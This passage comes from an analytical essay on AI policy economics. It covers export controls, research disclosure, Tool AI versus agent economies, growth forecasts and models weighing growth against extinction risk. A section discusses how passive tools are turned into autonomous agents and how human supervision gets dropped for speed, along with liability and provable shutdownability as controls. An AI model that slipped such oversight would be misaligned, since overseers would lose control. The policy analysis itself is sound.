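In a survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven countries, also described by Ambec and colleagues, stricter rules led to more environmental innovation, which improved business performance, but not by enough to offset the direct cost of the rules. However, the survey's measures were rough. Herzer (2025), in *Environmental Policy and Environmental R&D in the Private Sector*, points out that it recorded how important managers thought the policies were, not how strict they were. It also recorded whether a company had a budget for environmental research, but not how large the budget was.

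Fabrizi, Gentile and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of environmental regulation on innovation and international competitiveness*, support both the weak and strong versions with country-level data. They found that regulation increased innovation and exports, with larger effects in countries with more polluting economies. This could be true even if the average company loses money, because a country can gain when business shifts from companies that adapt badly to those that adapt well.

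The strong version is most plausible when companies have overlooked easy improvements. AI companies in a close race have probably overlooked few ways to make their products more capable. They may have neglected more improvements in safety, since a company that pays for safety research gets only part of the benefit.

### Chip export controls and Chinese developers

American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are the closest real-world test of a compute cap. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the restrictions forced Chinese developers to invent more efficient methods and may have made China more competitive. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 model using H800 chips, which are subject to export restrictions. Its training costs were about $6 million, compared with roughly $100 million for American competitors. On a public leaderboard,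 the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure.

Chinese developers clearly kept innovating under the controls, but it is much harder to establish whether the controls made them more innovative. DeepSeek's training cost was about one seventeenth of the American figure, though methods were improving quickly everywhere. If efficiency triples each year, any developer could expect a 17-fold saving after about two and a half years. At the tenfold annual rate that Epoch AI's Anson Ho estimates, it would take little more than a year. How much of DeepSeek's saving can be attributed to the controls therefore depends partly on the age of the American models in the comparison. Abiri also acknowledges that DeepSeek's full development cost was probably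 much higher than $6 million.

Chinese companies also worked around the controls by stockpiling chips and renting computing power abroad, and some allegedly used distillation to copy American models. These workarounds could explain some of the progress that Abiri attributes to efficiency. The article also cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no evidence that export controls harmed innovation, and found more research spending and patents at the affected companies. This result may not apply to AI developers.

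Evidence from 2026 suggests that the controls held back China's computing power much more than its models. In November, one of China's largest data centers still had only a small fraction of the capacity of the biggest American one, partly because Huawei makes so few chips. In December, DeepSeek said that Huawei's newest chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of its models (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, December 2026). This is progress toward replacing Nvidia, though running a model is easier than training one. America's lead in models still seems to be only about six to eight months, but the estimates are too rough to show whether the lead is growing.

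Efficiency is also a difficult way to make up for a shortage of chips. A country with a tenth of its rival's compute needs methods ten times as efficient to match it, and falls behind again if the rival copies them. DeepSeek has published technical reports on its models, which makes its methods easier to copy.

For a slowdown, the main danger is that a compute cap would encourage research that makes the cap obsolete. If a cap raised the yearly gain in efficiency from threefold to fourfold, effective compute under it would grow about 1,000-fold in five years instead of 243-fold. A cap could also slow efficiency gains, because some of the biggest algorithmic gains seem to depend on large training runs. The Chinese experience is not enough to tell which would happen, because Chinese developers could still learn from American labs that faced no cap. Under a global cap, there would be no legally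 trained larger models to learn from.

### Whether regulation helps AI companies innovate

Abiri argues more broadly that countries do not need to give up safety rules to stay competitive. Some of the evidence comes from AI itself. IBM reports that adopting common standards for recording where data came from cut the time needed to approve outside data by 58%. In China, regulators delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by about six months for a security assessment, but once the paperwork was standardized, most leading Chinese models passed within weeks. By March 2025, 346 generative AI services had registered. A new rule can therefore be burdensome at first and much less so once regulators and companies have learned how to apply it.

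Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which companies test new products under supervision. The sandbox shortened the average time to authorization by 40%, and participants raised 15% more funding. California required carmakers to sell zero-emission vehicles, and Abiri credits that rule with starting the electric car revolution and helping to create Tesla.

These examples are good evidence against the claim that every safety rule means losing the race, but they are less convincing as evidence that regulation speeds up innovation. IBM adopted its standards voluntarily and reported its own results. The sandbox example compares a helpful licensing process with a slower one, so it can't show whether requiring a license is better than not requiring one. The California rule redirected research toward a particular product, much as the Montreal Protocol did. Abiri also cites an analysis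 of 58 environmental studies as confirming that regulation consistently drives innovation. That analysis appears to be *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, whose finding was about green innovation.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whom Abiri cites, attributes Europe's shortage of large technology companies more to fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policies and inflexible labor markets than to the regulation that critics often blame. In one survey, 43% of British founders were considering moving their headquarters abroad. The organization that ran it highlighted shortages of funding and AI talent, which would remain if Europe repealed its technology laws.

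The French and app-market studies are the strongest evidence on the other side because they measured how companies responded to actual rules, though neither was about AI. Opponents of the EU's AI Act have relied more on forecasts, such as the Center for Data Innovation's 2021 argument that compliance would add overhead to all AI spending. By April 2025, the European Commission was asking for advice on reducing the Act's burden on smaller companies.

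The EU has since delayed some of the Act's most demanding rules. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The delay suggests that lawmakers took complaints about cost or readiness seriously. It also means that nobody can yet measure how the duties affect innovation once they apply.

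The duties could still have affected innovation before taking effect. Janßen and colleagues point out that an approaching law can discourage new products because developers expect to earn revenue over several years. Postponing the duties reduces that pressure for now, but it also penalizes companies that prepared early, and others may wait to see whether the dates move again. Even good data on the duties would be a poor guide to the effects of a compute cap, because the duties govern how companies use AI in sensitive areas, not how powerful a model they may train.

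### Publishing all AI research

Plan A says that making companies publish their research would reduce the pressure to build more capable AI. Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works at the evaluation group METR, says that, roughly speaking, everyone could then see whatever any AI researcher could see, including training code and new designs, and run the same experiments. Model weights and customer data would stay secret.

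Suppose a new training method earns a company $100 million for each month that competitors lack it. If they need six months to work it out, the company earns $600 million. If they can read the code and copy it within two weeks, it earns about $50 million. The company would spend $200 million on the research in the first case but not in the second. Plan A predicts that AI will become more like a mature industry in which many companies sell similar products.

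But publishing research also makes further research easier. AI advanced rapidly when its leading labs published much of their work, and Abiri describes the field's openness as one reason new capabilities spread so quickly. Plan A also expects some of the motivation to survive, because many researchers enjoy making AI more capable and better models would increase sales for the whole industry. Openness could therefore slow progress or speed it up, depending on whether the lost profit matters more than the shared knowledge. Plan A doesn't rely only on weakening the profit motive to slow progress, because governments could also ban methods they considered dangerous.

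The same loss of profit would discourage safety research. For example, a safety technique might cost $200 million to develop and be worth $50 million to each of five companies. The research is worth doing because the total gain would be $250 million, but no company would pay for it alone if it could wait and copy the result for free. This is a free-rider problem. A subsidy of just over $150 million would make the research worthwhile for one company.

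Plan A suggests temporary patents as another option. These would also restore the incentive, but the reward would be permission to deploy more of the capability that the slowdown is meant to limit. Requiring every company to contribute to safety research, or to adopt techniques that need further investment, could also help. Ambec and colleagues describe a model in which companies underinvest because competitors capture part of the benefit, and a rule that forces all of them to adopt cleaner technology raises investment across the industry. Within AI, the Porter hypothesis may therefore be most likely to hold for safety research.

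Full publication would be very difficult politically. Planned Obsolescence notes that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The author expects a more limited system based on outside auditors. In METR's review of four AI companies, the evaluators had to justify their questions in advance, and the companies could withhold information from publication. A system like that could catch some dangerous practices, but companies would keep most of their secrets, which would preserve the profit motive that Plan A is meant to weaken.

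### When each effect dominates

Compliance costs have done the most damage where they rose suddenly or were high compared with what a small developer could earn. The Frontier Act's spending thresholds largely avoid this problem, but Tool AI might not, because even a small company that builds an autonomous system would have to quantify and justify the system's chance of failure.

Research has moved elsewhere when a rule covered only some funders or countries and scientists had other ways to continue. Pacing AI development by law is the approach most vulnerable to this if only one country adopts it. A lead in chips would help that country keep its companies, at least until other countries built enough data centers to attract them.

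Redirection has worked best when the rules bound all the main competitors, companies believed the rules would last, and researchers had a promising alternative to work on. A verified slowdown could meet the first two conditions, but the third depends on technical progress that no treaty can guarantee. A good enough alternative could also make universal agreement less important. In a two-country version of their model, Acemoglu and colleagues found that regulation in the richer region alone may be enough to prevent a global disaster if clean technology is a close substitute for dirty technology. By the same logic, one country could adopt Tool AI first and hope others would choose its products because they were better, but this would fail if general AI remained far more useful.

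D/acc relies mainly on encouraging defensive technology, such as better vaccines and more secure power grids. These don't replace general AI agents, so customers who buy defensive technology will still want the agents. Subsidies could therefore produce much more defensive research without drawing many people or much money away from frontier AI development.

The effect on total innovation is the hardest to predict, because most of the studies measured one industry or one kind of invention. The case for an increase is strongest where companies were neglecting research that would benefit all of them. A halt would deliberately give up the most innovation, since it bans research that advances general AI. Whether narrow AI gained from a halt would depend on how many of the displaced researchers stayed in the field and whether investors would still fund their work.

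## Whether restricted AI could still deliver most of the benefits

Innovation could continue under a limit on AI and still disappoint people if the permitted AI was a poor substitute for what the limit ruled out. Tool AI is the pathway most vulnerable to this problem, because its supporters say the world would lose very little by forgoing AGI, at least for now.

### What people could have without AGI

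Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, sorts AI systems by autonomy (acting on their own), generality (adapting to many kinds of task) and intelligence, or capability (doing difficult mental work well). He defines AGI as a system that has all three. Humans also have all three, so AGI could replace them outright, whereas a system that lacks one leaves people with something essential to do.

| What the system lacks | Aguirre's example | What people still do |
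|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A capable, general system that is passive | Decide what to ask and act on the answers |
| Generality | A self-driving car | Everything except the driving |
| High intelligence | A trustworthy but limited personal assistant | The difficult work |

Aguirre argues in Keep The Future Human that restricted AI systems can supply "(almost) everything humanity wants". The world already has nuclear physicists and medical researchers, so AI only has to make them more productive. Many of the most capable systems, such as those that recognize speech or make scientific predictions, are narrow and fit easily under the compute caps he proposes. Engineers could also combine limited systems into a larger one that is both general and capable, provided people can monitor how the parts work together. He concedes that curing all diseases would take longer this way, and considers that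 a real drawback.

A tool's value depends partly on its design. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes radiologists using CheXpert, a system that reads medical images. When a radiologist and the software disagreed, the radiologist could only choose between the two answers. A system built for collaboration might have helped them reach a third diagnosis.

According to the Foresight Institute's scenario, which develops the same idea, nearly every expert interviewed for it preferred a Tool AI future, at least for the near term. This surprised one reader, whose own survey on the Effective Altruism Forum had found only one of 39 people voting to ban AI agents. The results probably differ because the survey implied a permanent ban, while Foresight's interviewees mostly had an interim stage in mind. The premise is much easier to satisfy for an interim stage, because tools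 only have to deliver the benefits that can't wait, whereas under a permanent limit they would have to deliver nearly all the benefits.

### RAND's estimate of the gap

Aguirre's argument is weakest if progress is held back by a shortage of good researchers. Tools can make each researcher more productive, but agents could add as many new researchers as there are chips to run them. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a RAND report from October 2025, tries to put a number on the difference by comparing two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, it can replace them and make copies of itself. Output in the two worlds is

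Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1 − α)

Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (L + ωN))^(1 − α)

Here K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, L is the number of human workers, N is the number of AI agents, and ω is how many workers each agent is worth. Sytsma sets α at 0.35, so ten times as much labor with the same capital and technology would raise output about 4.5 times. The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the economy has bought. Research raises A in both worlds, though new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. Tools make human researchers more productive, while agents do research themselves.

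Nobody knows the right values for most of the inputs about AI, so Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations, each with a random combination from ranges like these:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Extra research from giving a human researcher AI tools | 10% to 90% |
| Production work done by one agent | 1 to 10 human workers |
| Research done by one agent | 1 to 20 human researchers |
| Share of GDP invested in computing hardware | 0.3% to 10% |
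| Earliest year in which agents can replicate themselves | 2026 to 2030 |

Sytsma classes the productivity of agents as "highly speculative" and the replication date as "pure speculation". The results were:

| | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

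Agent World's economy grew faster than Tool World's by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6, and ended up about 3.6 times as large. Tool World grew slightly faster in about 2% of simulations.

The 3.6-fold difference in size is larger than the 3.8-point difference in growth would suggest, because a few extreme simulations raise the average size of the economy much more than they raise the average growth rate. After 20 years, an economy growing at 5.8% should be (1.058 ÷ 1.02)^20, or about 2.1 times, as large as one growing at 2%. If agents produced growth of 4.3% in nine simulations and 19% in a tenth, average growth would be about 5.8%, as in Sytsma's results. Nine of the economies would then be about 1.6 times as large as Tool World's, but the tenth would be 22 times as large, which raises the average to 3.6. At the median growth rates in the table, the gap after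 20 years is only about 1.7-fold, which is a better guide to a typical simulation.

Part of the gap follows from how Sytsma set up the two worlds. In the model, tools raise output only by speeding up research, so using one doesn't directly help an accountant or a nurse get more done. Sytsma says it is unsurprising that Agent World usually does better, since the size of the human population limits growth only in Tool World. Aguirre would also allow self-driving cars and modest autonomous assistants, which could replace some workers, so his version of Tool AI would probably do better than Sytsma's.

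But restricted AI might still miss the fastest growth. In the simulations, agents made little difference to growth while they were less than a quarter of the research workforce. Where they made up 90% or more, Agent World was growing at least 25 percentage points faster than the other economy by 2045. If that pattern is right, allowing a few agents into research would recover only a small part of the growth lost under a ban. The loss would also be hard to see at first, because the two economies take 10 to 15 years to diverge in most simulations.

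The most important assumption is that AI safety is already solved. Sytsma's agents do no harm and pursue no goals of their own, and the economy adopts them without social disruption or political backlash. The 3.6-fold difference is therefore an estimate of the gain if everything goes well, which is much more than the expected gain from building agents before anyone knows how to make them safe.

### A slowdown with a boom

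Plan A also limits AI but predicts much faster growth than Sytsma's agent economy achieves. According to Rodriguez and Cox, output in the scenario is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and governments use tradable permits for compute to hold growth to about one doubling a year. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, puts American growth at a little above 80% a year from then through 2039. A footnote in the scenario, which a reader quoted under the AI Futures Project's announcement, has world output rising about 200-fold during the 2030s, or an average of 70% a year. An economy growing by 80% a year expands as much in two years as Sytsma's average agent economy does in 20.

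The two forecasts differ mainly in how fast machines multiply. In Sytsma's forecast, economies spend at most 10% of GDP on computing hardware, and agents still depend on ordinary buildings and equipment. In Plan A, AIs and robots produce goods, including more robots and chips, so quickly that governments have to cap growth in robot and compute production at a factor of four each year. The reviewer expects the robot cap to slow economic growth significantly, and guesses that growth would be 30–60% a year under the weaker limits that governments are more likely to adopt. Over the seven years from 2033 to 2039, that would multiply output by 6 to 27, compared with about 61 at Plan A's rate.

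"We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. If his team is even roughly right, a slowdown in AI could bring faster growth than any country has ever had. But Plan A limits how capable AI becomes while leaving it free to work independently, so this is not evidence that tools are enough. In its scenario, AIs at the level of top experts do so much of the work by the mid-2030s that only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. Economically, that is an Agent World with a limit on intelligence. Limiting capability may therefore reduce growth much less than a rule that stops AI from replacing workers.

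Under a halt, the benefits of AI would have to come from existing models and narrow AI. Rodriguez and Cox report Kokotajlo's view that AI frozen at today's level would still change the economy roughly as much as the internet did, over about 20 years. That would be a large benefit by ordinary standards, though far smaller than the boom under Plan A.

### Why many economists doubt both forecasts

Most economists expect much less growth than either Plan A or Sytsma's average agent economy would bring. The median economist in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, expected the American economy to grow about 2.5% a year. Economists gave a 14% chance to a rapid scenario for 2030, in which AI performs at the level of highly competent chief executives and robots can work in any home or factory. They predicted growth of just 3.5% a year in that case,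 which would make the American economy 25% larger by 2050 than growth of 2.5% would.

Their reasons included trade tensions, an aging population, falling immigration and limits on energy and data center construction, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. Several of these reflect a more general argument about bottlenecks, which Sytsma traces to the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones. If even a few stages of innovation still need people, those stages limit the speed of the whole process. In a made-up example, a drug takes ten years to develop, including six years of clinical trials that nobody can hurry. If AI eliminated the other four years, new drugs would arrive only 1.7 times as fast.

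This skepticism helps the case for Tool AI. If agents would add only a percentage point to growth, the world gives up little by not building them. But bottlenecks matter less as machines take over more of the work, and in the rapid scenario machines outperform people at most physical and cognitive tasks. Growth would be as low as 3.5% in that scenario only if energy, construction, regulation or something else limited it very severely. The economists also answered before AI's mathematical results of the autumn.

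Other forecasts are much higher. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), at the Anthropic Institute, calculate that growth would reach 15% a year if AI performed almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. If AI improved only modestly, it would add less than half a percentage point to growth. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists older forecasts of 1.5 extra points a year from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. Across the literature, forecasts of AI's yearly contribution range from 0.1 to 30 points, according to *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026). Economics alone therefore can't settle whether limiting agents would cost people almost nothing or most of the wealth they might have had.

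### What narrow and general systems have achieved

GDP also poorly measures the cures and discoveries that many people want from AGI. The best evidence that narrow systems can provide these is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins from their amino acid sequences. In 2020 it predicted many structures about as accurately as laboratory experiments could. By 2022 its developers had released predictions for around 200 million proteins, and two of them shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold did this without AI agents, and biologists decide what to do with its predictions. But predicting protein structures is an unusually well-defined problem with a large public collection of known structures to learn from, and many scientific problems have neither advantage.

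General models had much wider success in 2026. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said the proof introduces a completely new construction. On December 4, OpenAI published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026). In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (LessWrong, December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months.

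Google DeepMind's agents worked with human experts to find two weaknesses in an old form of RSA encryption, as Digg reported in *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (November 2026). People had also searched for years for the origin of the unexplained "seed" numbers behind widely used American encryption standards. An internal Claude model worked it out in less than half an hour, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026).

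These results are strong evidence against relying on narrow AI alone, since nobody had to build a separate system for each problem. They are weaker evidence against Aguirre's version of Tool AI, which allows a general and highly capable system as long as it is passive. A proof is useful to mathematicians, and a computer can check it, even if the AI that found it can't do anything else. The experts who guided DeepMind's agents also worked roughly as Aguirre recommends. His compute caps might still have ruled out some of these results. The 10²⁷ FLOP limit was above any training run when he proposed it in March 2025, but the models behind the 2026 results may have needed more.

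Mathematics is also the field where a passive system loses least, because mathematics needs no laboratory. In medicine, an agent that could run its own experiments around the clock would have a bigger advantage over a tool that waits for instructions, although clinical trials would slow both.

Removing one property does not make a system safe either. Aguirre says an expert virology system should face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive, because a person could use its answers to cause great harm. Some benefits people want from AI therefore come with dangers that Tool AI would reduce but not remove.

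### How tools turn into agents

Even if tools could supply most of the benefits, people might still build agents. The independent researcher Gwern argues this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. As Sytsma summarizes it, agents inherently outperform tools at many tasks and are more economically efficient, so users and developers will keep choosing them.

As AI gets faster, human supervision slows the work by a larger factor, which gives companies more reason to remove it. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and a person spends ten minutes checking each one. If the AI needs a minute for each step, the task takes 550 minutes with supervision and 50 without, so supervision makes it 11 times slower. If a faster AI needs only six seconds for each step, supervision makes the task about 100 times slower.

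Turning a tool into an agent can also be easy. Developers surround a model with software, known as scaffolding, that feeds its output back to it and lets it search the web or run programs. A customer could do this to a model sold as a passive tool, so a rule against agents would have to cover the software people build around a model as well as the model itself.

Events since Aguirre's essay support Gwern. Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that autonomy lagged behind AI's other abilities, though companies were already calling 2025 the "year of the agent". In 2026, the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, usually skeptical of dramatic claims about AI, described mounting evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no supervision and without getting stuck. The financial incentive is also large. Sytsma's median estimate is that having agents that can replicate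 themselves one year sooner would be worth about 60% of a year's GDP, with a range from 20% to 380%.

Aguirre's main near-term remedy is liability. A developer whose system combined high autonomy, generality and intelligence would face strict liability, so it would pay for any harm the system caused even if it had been careful. Executives could in some cases face criminal charges. Developers who showed that their system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable would be exempt from these rules and owe damages only if they were at fault. Liability would also be "joint and several", so anyone responsible for a system could owe the full damages. That might discourage companies from selling a tool that they knew customers would turn into an agent.

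Liability could lead developers to choose restricted AI, but it is a weaker deterrent when the damage exceeds what they can pay. Suppose an agent would earn its developer $2 billion more than a tool, but has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so a developer that had to pay for all of it would choose the tool. But a company worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $1 billion and it would build the agent. Criminal liability could help, because executives can't escape prison through their company's bankruptcy, though it would be little use against a catastrophe that also destroyed the courts.

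Aguirre agrees that liability is ultimately the wrong mechanism for preventing large-scale risks. He still favors it, partly because lawmakers could introduce it quickly, before regulators had written detailed standards. He would also let judges order dangerous work to stop. By May 2026, in *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, he was combining liability with limits on access, external guardrails and international cooperation.

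His most ambitious remedy is for engineers to build a system with a particular property, such as that a person can always shut it down, and then prove mathematically that it has that property. When he wrote the essay, this was possible only for short programs and simple properties, but he expected AI to make it possible for much more complex software. The past year's progress in computer-checked mathematics makes that more plausible. But a proof covers only what people have managed to define, and "a person can shut this down" is far easier to define than "this will do no serious harm".

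## How much growth a lower risk of catastrophe is worth

If agents or superintelligence would make people much richer, whether to limit them depends on how much of that wealth people should give up for a lower risk of extinction. Economists have built several models of this tradeoff. The results vary widely, mainly because the models differ in their assumptions about how much good extra wealth does, what waiting achieves and whose lives count.

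### When to stop taking the risk

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, works out how long a society should keep using a technology that enriches it but might destroy it. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption at a rate g and carries a probability d of human extinction. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance of having survived is e^(−dT). Let u(c) be the benefit, or utility, that a person gets from consuming c each year, and count extinction as zero. The society should then choose T to maximize

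e^(−dT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

One more year of AI adds g × c × u′(c) to utility, where u′(c) is the benefit of a little more consumption. It also brings a probability d of losing all of u(c). The society should stop when the gain and the expected loss are equal, which happens when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/d

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the average American. A typical US estimate of the value of a 40-year-old's life is $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years, and average consumption is around $40,000 a year.

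Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year and the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, so g/d is 10. The society should keep going until it is rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten years of consumption instead of six. How rich that is depends on γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The table sets today's consumption at 1.

| γ | Utility | Value of a year of life | Consumption at the stopping point | Years of AI | Chance of survival |
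|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 6 + ln c | 6 + ln c | 55 | 40 | 67% |
| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 7c − 1 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 96% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 98% |

With logarithmic utility, 6 + ln c reaches 10 when consumption is e⁴, or about 55 times today's level. Consumption growing at 10% a year takes 40 years to reach that level, and the chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.4), or 67%. With γ = 2, 7c − 1 reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% above today's level, which takes about 4.5 years.

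If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, g/d would be 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the society should not use the AI at all, whatever the value of γ. At 10% growth, the highest acceptable yearly risk is 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7%. Jones says the 1% and 2% figures are completely made up, and nobody can measure the real risk precisely enough to tell whether it is above or below 1.7%.

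### Why the curvature of utility matters so much

Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. With γ at 2, the first doubling adds 0.5, the next adds 0.25, and utility cannot exceed 7. It is already 6 today, so even unlimited wealth would raise it by only a sixth, and people who are already comfortable would be risking nearly everything they value for that small gain.

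The stopping points reflect this. A 67% chance of a life worth 10 has an expected value of 6.7, clearly better than the certain 6 from never using the AI. With γ at 2, the best possible gamble is a 96% chance of a life worth 6.36, which has an expected value of about 6.1, barely better than 6.

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone immediately or delivers its benefits. Even for infinite consumption, a society with γ = 2 should accept a risk of at most 7.1%. With logarithmic utility, it should accept any risk short of certain extinction for the same benefit. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing, and that conclusion is a good reason not to rely on logarithmic utility for such decisions.

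### Longer lives

AI might also cure diseases, which would change the acceptable risk of extinction more than extra wealth would. The table gives the highest one-time risk that the society in Jones's model should accept for AI that raises growth from 2% to 10%.

| γ | AI doesn't affect mortality | AI halves mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In the model, halving mortality would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. A longer life adds years instead of making each year richer, so the ceiling on utility doesn't limit the benefit. Like the danger, the benefit also changes people's chance of being alive.

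But this is a reason to accept the risk only if safer AI couldn't deliver the same cures. If restricted AI also halved mortality, people would live longer either way, and the risky AI's only advantage would be faster growth. In Jones's model with γ at 2, the acceptable risk would then fall from 29% to about 4%. Much of the case for taking a large risk therefore depends on whether Tool AI, or AI capped at the level of top human experts, could do the medical research. Astral Codex Ten predicts that Plan A will bring a cure for cancer by 2035 without superintelligence.

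### What a percentage point of risk is worth

If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that this is more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Removing one percentage point of extinction risk is therefore worth roughly 1.2 years of GDP, even if future generations are given no weight.

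In a RAND study comparing an economy of AI tools with an economy of AI agents, Sytsma calculates that giving up agents through 2045 would need to bring benefits, such as greater safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times annual GDP. The range reflects different attitudes to risk. If this is the total for the whole period, it equals, on Jones's figures, the value of reducing extinction risk by 1.0 to 2.4 percentage points. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Giving up agents would therefore be worthwhile if it removed half of a 5% risk, a reduction of 2.5 percentage points.

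This break-even point could move in either direction. Sytsma's estimate assumes that agents are safe, so the expected loss from forgoing them is smaller than the estimate. But the calculation omits gains after 2045, when an economy with agents would still be larger. The hardest condition to meet is that the limit lowers the risk rather than moving it abroad or postponing it.

Jones's 2025 paper also estimates how much a society should spend on safety. In the main example, AI brings a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, safety spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best amount in this example is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with other assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of them.

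The 15.8% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's value of a life. Ten years of spending at that level would cost about $134,000 per person, while cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000. The formula appears to count the cost of only one year but the safety benefits of all ten. If all ten years of costs are included, the same assumptions justify no spending at a 1% risk and about 8% of GDP a year at a 5% risk. Large sacrifices are therefore justified only if the risk is several percent or safety measures work much better than Jones assumes. Cheap measures, such as the inspection hardware in Plan A, are easier to justify.

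In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. Their argument doesn't depend on longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people who might live in the distant future.

### Whether growth can make the world safer

Jones's models include no extinction risk from life without advanced AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, assume instead that existing technology is dangerous. If the world stopped developing and the yearly risk of extinction stayed at 0.1%, its chance of surviving 1,000 years would be only 37%. A long future is possible only if the risk eventually falls toward zero.

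Faster growth could reduce the risk of catastrophe in two ways. First, it could shorten the time the world spends at a dangerous level of technology. If a stage with a 0.5% yearly risk lasts 40 years, the world has an 82% chance of surviving it. If growth twice as fast cuts the stage to 20 years, the chance is 90%. Second, growth makes people richer, and richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Risk might therefore rise at first and then fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In the 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

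This argument is strong against stopping all technological progress but much weaker against limiting AI. The result for a dangerous stage assumes that every technology that affects the risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce the risk of pandemics more than changing the pace of all research. D/acc takes the same approach.

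The result also assumes that the danger comes from time spent with a technology. If it comes from building the technology at all, building it sooner brings the risk forward without reducing it, and stopping beforehand avoids it. Much of the worry about superintelligence is about this second kind of danger. Plan A tries to get the safety benefits of growth while delaying superintelligence.

The Kuznets curve also depends on people spending some of their greater wealth on safety. A commenter on an earlier version of the theory, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, repeats Carl Shulman's criticism that it treats safety policy as a single decision by the whole world. Rival companies and governments make their own decisions. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) accept that a lack of coordination could prevent the shift to safety. They add that the shift might never happen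 if developers lock in an AI's values before people recognize the danger.

Economists can expect richer societies to care more about safety without concluding that growth should speed up. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats this tendency as a reason to give safety more weight relative to faster growth. It suggests that if transformative AI is near, spending a few years bringing safer technologies forward could be quite valuable.

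### Learning before adopting

A society could also adopt a risky technology one industry at a time. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If disaster strikes, some industries cannot switch back to the old technology, and the new one does more damage the more capable it has become.

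Waiting provides information, because each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is coming. In one example, the technology initially has a 20% chance of being disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to appear on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming falls to about 8%. The best policy is to adopt the technology first in the least dangerous industries and add the others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one.

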